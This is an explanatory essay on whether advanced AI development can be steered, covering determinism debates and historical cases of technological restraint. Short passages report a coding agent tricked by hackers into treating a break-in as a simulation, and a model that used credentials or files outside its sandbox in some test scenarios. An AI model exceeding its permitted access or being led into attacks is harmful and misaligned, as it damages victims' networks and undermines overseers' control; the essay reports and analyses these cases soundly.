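# Can advanced AI be steered toward beneficial outcomes?

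## What does it mean to steer AI development?

Steering AI development means deliberately changing which AI systems people build, in what order, how fast or with what aims, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Engineers and executives at AI companies try to do this, as do legislators, investors, campaigners and academics. They disagree over where AI should go, and some observers doubt that anyone can do more than adapt to whatever competition and technical possibility produce. A few of the people and groups trying to steer AI use the word themselves. *Our Position on AI* (2024), a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, gives the institute's mission as "to steer transformative technology towards benefiting life".

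An attempt to steer AI development succeeds only if it has a counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A rule that requires companies to do what they were going to do anyway has no such effect, even if it sounds strict.

The effect of an attempt to steer AI development is sometimes easy to identify. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed the US government its plans before launching its GPT-5.6 models in 2026. It then opened the models to a small group of trusted partners first, and said it did so at the government's request. Given that explanation, the launch would very probably have gone differently without the request. It is much harder to say how much harm the smaller launch prevented, if any.

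More often, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was improving them about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR's figure does not prove that the call achieved nothing, though a reader of Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), whose title translates as "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", could easily take it that way. Most of the period METR measured came before the call, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved in October without it.

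A response to harm also begins to steer AI development only when it changes later systems. In August 2026 hackers attacked seven companies with the help of Cursor, a coding agent, which they had tricked into treating the break-in as a simulation, as Mediasat reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps for a user.) Repairing the victims' networks and looking for the hackers would not change the next generation of coding agents. A developer could begin to steer by training its next agent to recognise the trick, as could a legislature by making developers liable for such attacks.

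People can try to steer four things. One is whether a technology is built at all. The Future of Life Institute wants a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

They can also try to change the order in which capabilities reach people. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, blocks high-risk requests, such as those for code that exploits a security flaw. Claude Mythos 5.2 answers such requests for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. This lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Engineers at Mozilla have spent the year hardening the Firefox browser with successive Claude models, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)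 quotes one engineer as saying that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The general strategy is known as differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. In this case, the head start lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model without the blocks.

Speed is a separate matter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The leading companies did not pause. The institute credits the letter with starting conversations about regulation around the world, which would be a different counterfactual effect from the one the letter asked for.

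Finally, aims include both the purposes for which people build AI and the goals a system pursues once it is running. The institute wants investors to shift money from general systems that replace workers to systems for particular problems, such as medical research or tutoring.

A person can think we have a choice about one of these but not another. For example, Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* takes as settled that AI research will be automated and argues that the debate should be about how.

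### Four claims that need different evidence

Arguments about steering AI development often conflate the claims that steering is possible, that it is tractable, that a given attempt would improve outcomes, and that trying is justified.

One well-documented case of an action changing what would otherwise have happened is enough to show that steering is possible, and the GPT-5.6 preview is a small example. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of human choice. Its strong forms deny that steering is possible, at least for the large features of a technology's course.

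Tractability is how much a given amount of added effort changes the outcome. Evidence for it has to come from comparing effort with results over many attempts, including failures. A single government request was enough to alter one launch, while a 15-year moratorium on superintelligence would need rival states to agree on it and enforce it. Both could be possible and still require enormously different amounts of effort. *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a five-step argument for working on AI's challenges, and one step is the claim that this work is "tractable but neglected". Neglect strengthens the argument because the first person to work on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth.

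An action can change a great deal and still make things worse. METR's investigation of Anthropic raised this concern. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up in AI development would risk showing other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, but a disclosure meant to help outsiders oversee the technology could still accelerate it. Judging whether an attempt to steer AI would improve matters therefore requires a forecast of its side effects and some view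 of what counts as better.

Whether trying to steer AI is justified depends on all of this and on the alternatives. A low chance of success may be enough if the stakes are very high and failure would do little harm, but not if failure would leave things worse than inaction. People can be right to make an attempt without being confident that it will work, as long as they have some reason to think its likely benefits exceed its likely harms.

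### How a frontier model comes about, and who can intervene

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one starts with data and compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Hardware on this scale costs billions of dollars, so investors can intervene by supplying or withholding money. Chip suppliers can intervene by choosing whom to serve, and governments by restricting chip exports or refusing permission for data centres.

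In pretraining, software passes data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown, more than designed". Researchers choose the data and the architecture, and executives decide whether to allocate the compute. Outsiders can influence this stage mainly through the chips, money and laws a company depends on.

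A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Researchers change that through further training, in which they show the model examples of good answers and reward its better attempts. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests. Researchers influence the system's behavior most directly at this stage, and executives decide how much time and compute they get for it.

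The company's staff then test the model, sometimes followed by outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, includes evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Tests can inform people whatever the company does, but they steer development only if some result would change what the company does next, and executives mostly decide which results would. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) asked what results from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have changed the company's mind.

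Companies use models internally before releasing them, a stage that is easy to overlook. The speed-up that METR described came from models that Anthropic had not yet released, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that such systems have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Customers cannot intervene at this stage because they do not yet have the model, and governments can intervene only where a law or the company lets them see what is happening.

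At release, executives choose who gets access, with which safeguards and at what price. Governments can ask for changes, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. Customers influence development through what they buy. OpenAI's announcement of its November models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, emphasizes lower costs and better slides, spreadsheets and documents, which gives some idea of what paying businesses want. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its later influence, because anyone with the skill can then remove the model's trained refusals, a procedure that CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* calls "abliteration".

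### Alignment and governance

Proposals for steering AI fall mostly into two families. One is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers, or people more widely, intend. GreaterWrong's wiki article *AI alignment* compares this to pointing a rocket, and rejects the idea that engineers could first build an advanced AI and then separately arrange for it to produce good outcomes. It observes that bridge-builders have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that stay up. On this view, choosing a system's aims is part of building it, and the main places to intervene are training and testing.

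AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that constrain or direct those who build and use AI. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, advocates licensing, auditing, oversight and liability. Governance can apply at every stage, from the sale of chips to the terms on which AI systems are released.

Either can fail while the other succeeds. Consider Mythos 5.2 again. Suppose vetting works perfectly, so only honest organisations can use the model. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. In 3.1% of them, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, down from 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. An honest bank could still find the model entering parts of its network that it was not meant to access. Now suppose training has removed this behaviour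 completely, but a criminal group passes the vetting with false papers and tells the model it has permission to test a hospital's defences. The model could then do serious damage without any bad aims of its own, much as the Cursor agent did in August.

### How capable the systems are in late 2026

Development becomes a loop when a model in internal use helps build its successor. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others use it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reserves the term for full automation and uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI.

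Developers report that their frontier systems now complete projects that used to occupy teams of specialists. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days to write a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop, and that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says that AI writes over 90% of the company's code under engineers' supervision, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. In July, none of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though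 it is very uncertain about that share. People still direct the work. METR learned at Anthropic that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, and it thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate the company's AI research. As of October, Sarma and colleagues knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

These figures deserve some caution because the capability claims come from companies with products to sell, and METR's estimate rests on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. They are still relevant to how much time anyone has to steer AI development. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, though it also says there are reasons progress could slow. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next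 12 months, but it changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion. If the present rate did hold, then in the two years it might take to draft and pass a law, Anthropic would make as much progress as it used to make in four.

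## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

A law can change the course of AI only if that course depends on what people decide. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that it mostly does not. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. In their view, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now.

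The three run Mechanize, a company devoted to automating all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Engineers are easier to recruit if they believe that somebody else would otherwise build the same systems. This is a reason to check the essay's examples carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

### The case for a fixed course

Barnett and colleagues note that discoveries have prerequisites. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make telescopes, and to generate electricity before they could install electric lights. These dependencies form a "tech tree", a term from strategy games. Barnett and colleagues think that people discover this tree and cannot choose its shape.

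The prerequisites for an invention show only when it is not yet possible. To show that the course of technology is fixed, one must also show that people invent things soon after they become possible. The evidence offered for this is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither knowing of the other, worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. The world's smelters still use this process. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart, in March and April 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth entry of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. The sociologist Robert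 K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, called independent multiple discovery in science "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one".

As a recent example, they estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model as capable as GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Isolated societies provide another kind of evidence. The Aztecs whom Hernán Cortés met in Mexico in 1519 had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet according to Barnett and colleagues, both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids, used currency and the concept of zero, and lived under a monarch with a nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and compare this to how vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like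 eyes.

Barnett and colleagues argue that even if people foresee a technology and try to refuse it, they will fail whenever it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They cite the spread of nuclear weapons and strong encryption, and attribute the absence of human cloning to its slow benefits. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so they expect any country that declined it to fall far behind. They conclude that somebody will build advanced AI, including agents that replace workers entirely.

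### What simultaneous invention proves

The near ties are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had taken up another trade, Héroult would still have invented the aluminium process in the same year. A simple calculation shows why this is so common. Suppose five teams work independently on a problem and each has an even chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

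Now suppose that all five teams keep going, but a new law or a loss of funding cuts each one's chance from 50% to 10%. The chance that anyone succeeds within ten years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. We can't learn about such a case from the history of the telephone, because nobody was trying to hold back Bell, Gray and all their competitors together. Cases of simultaneous invention show what happens when several people are free to pursue the same idea and have good reason to, but not what would happen if they all agreed to stop or a government stopped them.

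Real teams are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Inventors who have never met may read the same science, buy similar equipment and hope to sell to similar customers. When two of them make the same invention at about the same time, the cause may be an earlier decision that affected both. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago points out that the AI industry depends on several such decisions. Google published the design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Without these choices, the money and compute for later models would probably have arrived at a different time.

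Drago thinks they brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, since Google already had the transformer and might have built much the same models a few years later. But even a few years would matter a lot to anyone trying to prepare for the technology.

Another problem with arguing from near ties is that nobody keeps a list of the inventions that people could have made but did not. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Cornelius Drebbel built a steerable submarine in 1620, but more than 150 years passed before anyone used one in combat. Submarines may have needed better propulsion and air supply first, which would be consistent with the tech tree. Even so, we cannot tell how soon inventions usually appear after they become possible if we look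 only at the ones that appeared quickly.

The date of an invention also doesn't determine what people do with it. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but Chinese writing has thousands of characters, and making type for all of them was laborious. Printing spread quickly in Europe, where printers needed type for only a small alphabet. In AI, the same model can have different effects depending on its safeguards, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

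Drago also doubts that AI researchers are very replaceable. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when the researcher declined, reportedly had to add another half a billion. But offers that large are also consistent with researchers being replaceable. A researcher who puts Meta six months ahead of its rivals could be worth that much to Meta, even if the rivals would have made the same discovery six months later.

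### Societies that took other paths

The comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards holds only in broad outline, and one of the most obvious differences is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though they had roads. The Maya built raised causeways, often ten to twelve feet wide and surfaced with lime cement, and one runs almost perfectly straight for more than sixty miles.

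Some historians explain the missing carts by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The wheelbarrow argument is stronger for the Aztecs, who had no llamas. At the very least, a society can know a useful principle for centuries and leave it unused, so a technology won't necessarily be adopted promptly just because it is possible.

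Determinists could reply that premodern societies are a poor guide to modern ones. Matthijs Maas examines this reply in *No True Scotland*. The title plays on the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by dismissing each counterexample as not a genuine case. Maas finds problems with all the tests people use to decide which societies count as technological civilisations. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monumental buildings, roads and an army, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations have them. Enduring works of art are an unreliable test because so much has disappeared. For example, in the second century the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Counting only societies that treated their people well would exclude many technically accomplished empires, and counting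 only the most resilient ones would introduce survivorship bias.

Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so whether a society helped to bring it about is a difficult test to apply, though a tempting one. If cheap coal was decisive, then geography and mining mattered most, and many other technologies could have developed differently. If the printing press was decisive, a different set of earlier inventions was essential.

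Maas accepts that we can learn more about modern technology from recent societies than from ancient ones, but rightly asks that we give unusual cases some weight. Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois, had a complex hierarchy and dominated its region without a writing system, although Barnett and colleagues count writing among the things that civilisations converge on. Such cases make it likely that more paths are viable than a handful of famous empires would suggest, but they don't show how many are open to an industrial economy.

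Robert Heilbroner, an economic historian whom Maas quotes, thought that capitalism narrows the paths technology can take. He described an "economic force field" that guides how people apply new techniques, and held that this made technical change easier to explain in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. If he was right, the regular patterns in technical change come from a particular kind of economy, and people could change which technologies inventors work on by changing what is profitable.

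### Competition as the mechanism

Scholars of technology mostly use "determinism" to dismiss a view. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that the term covers several claims worth separating, including claims about technology's autonomy, or how far it develops by its own logic, and about how strongly it shapes society.

Someone can believe that technology shapes society without believing that the course of technology is fixed. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to Mechanize, argues that farming methods have had deep effects on societies. Rice needs irrigation that a large group has to fund and coordinate, while wheat suits family farms. Ploughing rewards physical strength more than hoeing does, so women in hoe-using societies could do more of the valuable work, and those societies became less patriarchal. But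 the essay rejects the idea that people have no influence over where technology goes.

The claims also vary in strength. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, and a weaker form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has more influence.

According to Dafoe, people disagree about this because they study technology at different scales. Social constructivists, who explain a technology by the interests and interpretations of the people around it, can look closely at a single design and find plenty of choice. Someone who compares whole continents over centuries finds much less. For example, whether a king buys muskets this year may depend on which adviser he likes. But after two centuries beside well-armed neighbours, his kingdom will probably have either bought guns or lost its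 independence, almost regardless of which advisers its kings liked.

Dafoe used the term "military-economic adaptationism" for the mechanism behind this. A new technology becomes available to many groups. Some adopt it, perhaps for reasons unrelated to competition, and become richer or stronger as a result. Their rivals then have to copy them or lose resources to them. After enough rounds, most of the surviving groups have the technology and the institutions needed to use it. Every group is free to choose, but those that choose differently become weaker or disappear.

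The historian Alex Roland, whose work Jedlička draws on, is more hopeful about the same process. In his metaphor, technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it, so they have a choice when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Dafoe answered in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's theory explains several things that the tech tree alone does not. Drago observes that societies in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they did not face the kind of competition that produces them. Drago offers this as a counterexample to Mechanize, but Dafoe's theory would predict it. Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries and could do without steam power. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan industrialised within a few decades.

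Competitive pressure is not always this strong. The Amish live without much modern technology inside a country that isn't trying to conquer them. Selection needs rivals, an advantage large enough to matter, and time. Over a period as short as the next few years, individual choices at a handful of AI companies can clearly affect what happens. But if AI speeds up research and production, rivals may overtake one another much faster than kingdoms did.

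This kind of determinism gives no particular reason for optimism, because competition favours whatever helps a group win, which may not be good for the people in it. *Water Above the Ocean* raises this concern about AI. Governments have often treated their citizens well because they needed their work, which they would no longer need if their economies were fully automated.

Dafoe treats military and economic competition as a special case of a broader process, sociotechnical selectionism, in which only some combinations of technology and social arrangement survive. Selection also happens when customers prefer some products, regulators approve some and reject others, and campaigners make some unacceptable. Jedlička adds that people may react to advanced AI before it arrives, based on what they expect from it, and that their conflicts could redirect its development. People can therefore change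 which technologies last by changing the conditions for survival, without having to persuade every inventor.

### Can the determinist thesis be tested?

Drago accuses Mechanize of narrowing its claim under pressure. Mechanize's essay begins with technology in general and ends with technologies that offer what Drago calls a "decisive advantage". But narrowing a claim isn't wrong in itself, and Dafoe's mechanism gives a reason to expect the narrower claim to hold.

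His accusation that the thesis cannot be falsified is more serious. If every technology that people adopt must have had a decisive advantage, and every technology they decline must have lacked one, no event could count against the thesis. To avoid this, a determinist has to say in advance which technologies have the advantage and how long people could resist them. Barnett and colleagues say that AI has it, but they are much vaguer about how long people could resist. They dismiss human cloning as a counterexample partly because a single human generation without it is little evidence. By that standard, a thirty-year delay in AI would not count against them either, although it would be an enormous success for anyone who wanted time to prepare.

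The history of silk is ambiguous in the same way. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, even though foreigners stood to make money from it. A determinist can point out that the secret eventually got out, but generations of Chinese producers kept their monopoly for their entire lives.

Barnett and colleagues also write as if humanity's ability to act together will not change. They say that forgoing a transformative technology altogether "seems to be beyond our capabilities", which may be true today. But people have built larger and more elaborate institutions over time, and better tools for forecasting and negotiation might help them coordinate more closely. Dafoe's mechanism depends on rivals being unable to bind one another. If they could make an agreement and check that everyone kept it, none would have to adopt a technology merely because the others might. However,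 coordination may not improve before the decisions about AI have to be made.

Another objection is that history depends on accidents. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. He was right, and a more obedient officer might have started a nuclear war. But a series of such accidents need not push the possible paths of technology further and further apart, because accidents can also cancel out, as when one laboratory loses its funding and another gets lucky. Petrov's decision mattered to technology because a nuclear war could have set it back by generations or ended it, but the incident is poor evidence that a world at peace might never have developed the microchip.

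The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture allows for that kind of catastrophe. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. Those efforts would cease if humanity went extinct, collapsed permanently, or decided to stop permanently. An earlier version of the entry covered only "important basic capabilities", which is more plausible because people may never bother to develop useless ones.

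The conjecture is even harder to refute than Mechanize's thesis, because "eventually" has no end date. It also implies much less, since it doesn't specify the order in which capabilities will arrive or whether people will use them. Drago cites Bostrom as one of the sources of differential technology development. That idea fits well with the conjecture, because if every important capability will eventually arrive, their order is one of the main things left to influence.

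### What people can still influence

The strongest version of determinism, in which the order, timing and manner of technological development are all more or less settled, does not hold up. Even Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and they write that the real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do so. If a start-up can hasten AI, a group of governments can presumably slow it down.

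Prerequisites constrain what can come next, but when those for several technologies are in place, people can choose which to develop first. Drago remarks that nobody needs bigger arrows before making bigger shields. In practice, attack and defence can be harder to separate. A model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so with Mythos 5.2 Anthropic could mainly influence who got to use it first.

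Because inventors can be replaced, one person's refusal to take part has a limited effect. An engineer who leaves an AI company may slow it slightly, and a rival may then overtake it. A rule that applies to every company avoids this problem, as long as companies cannot escape it by moving elsewhere.

Dafoe's mechanism leaves developers the least choice where rivalry is intense and the advantage is large. Even there, they can choose between designs that compete equally well. If customers do not care which of two sets of refusals a model has, and both cost the same to train, its developer can pick the better one. Where the safer design is slower or more expensive, a developer may need a lead over its rivals to adopt it, or a law that puts them at the same disadvantage.

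How a change happens can matter even when the change itself is certain. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the British Empire, which it describes as too expensive to last. The United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained power slowly and peacefully, and Indian independence displaced millions and left hundreds of thousands dead. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. This is path dependence, in which early choices make later ones easier or harder. The essay predicts a highly automated future but argues that it will go better if liberal democracies control AI and understand what is coming.

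## When have societies held back a technology they could have used?

If competition forces people to adopt whatever gives them an advantage, they should rarely pass up a valuable technology they could have used. Matthijs Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases where this happened, though he says many still need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans for radiological weapons. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller had planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

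### Why restraint is hard to count

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has worked. Few people hear about weapons that were never built, while the weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known. People may also assume that a government dropped a project because it would never have worked, when officials were worried about the risks or about breaking a treaty.

But a list like this can also make restraint look more common than it was, because some abandoned technologies were not worth having. One of Maas's cases is Project West Ford, in which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The needles worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. In other cases nobody meant to hold the technology back, so the delay isn't an example of steering. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries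 because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the Resisted Technological Temptations Project, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or harms to other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then investigate the promising ones. This is a good way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of the temptations that people gave in to. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases for the project: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

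### Stopping the research

No country has tried to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, the most discussed form of geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate). In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would directly cost $1 to 10 billion a year and bring global benefits of roughly $1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century. Indirect costs, such as lower solar power output, might add another $100 billion a year. Even with the least favourable of these numbers, the benefits would be about nine times the costs.

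Scientists held geoengineering back at a very early stage. Until 2006 they had a taboo on publishing papers about it, and only one or two appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult to arrange. Most climate scientists opposed them, and government funders tended to follow their advice. Teams attempted two experiments between 2010 and 2023, but environmental groups campaigned against them and neither went ahead. Large countries are unwilling to cool the planet without experiments on the risks, so blocking the experiments also prevents the technology from being used.

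Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, ask whether it could be more dangerous than climate change. If it could, governments may have rejected a risk not worth taking. They may also be waiting until warming does more harm, since the particles would take effect within months or years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly present the technology as an emergency remedy.

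Molecular biologists briefly stopped some of their own research in the 1970s. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped clone animal genes in bacteria, as Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

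In 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to halt two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into self-copying DNA, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume with containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, based on their recommendations.

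Outsiders did much to restrain recombinant DNA research, although Asilomar is famous as a case of scientists restraining themselves. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the evening NIH announced its rules for the research. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it failed to agree. In February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than NIH's, and it still became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

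Commercial competition put more strain on the rules elsewhere. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before Asilomar, and Yi writes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the NIH rules a remarkable success but think the original fears were greatly overstated. NIH relaxed some of its rules as researchers learned more. Asilomar is therefore a good model for a short pause while people work out the risks. It is much weaker evidence that researchers would spend decades avoiding something they knew to be dangerous and profitable.

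Restraint has lasted longer for human cloning. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. There is still no verified case of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues attribute this to how slowly the benefits of cloning would arrive. Their explanation is plausible, since few people would profit from cloning and infertile couples usually have other options. Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because it might prevent disease. Scientists called for a ban on certain uses of gene editing, much as Berg's group had done, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls born in China. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

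### Making a technology expensive or slow

Countries have treated nuclear power differently. In a second case study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger compares four of them. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and eventually got 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase it out after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut its last plants in April 2023.

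The United States kept its nuclear plants but almost stopped building new ones. Regulators repeatedly added safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

Public opposition was powerful in several of these countries, but nobody could direct it very precisely. Chernobyl was a strong argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument against all reactors. Even a referendum doesn't always settle the matter. Swedes voted to phase out nuclear power, as the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* recounts, but decades later Sweden still got more than 40% of its electricity from nuclear plants.

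Giving up nuclear power was expensive. Heninger cites a study that found closing half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, while extra air pollution killed 1,100 people a year. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth only $0.2 billion. For the United States, he estimates that moving 20% of electricity generation from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year, if better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. That estimate is probably too high now, because coal supplied only 20% of US electricity by 2022 and nuclear plants would have to replace all of it. If they replaced natural gas instead, they would save about 2,000 lives a year and very little money.

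The slowdown also reinforced itself. Manufacturers usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they produce more of it, as happened with solar power. With so few new reactors, builders had little chance to learn, so nuclear power stayed expensive and utilities had less reason to order more reactors. AI companies' demand for electricity is now adding pressure to build them. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute warns that efforts to fast-track nuclear plants for AI raise serious safety concerns.

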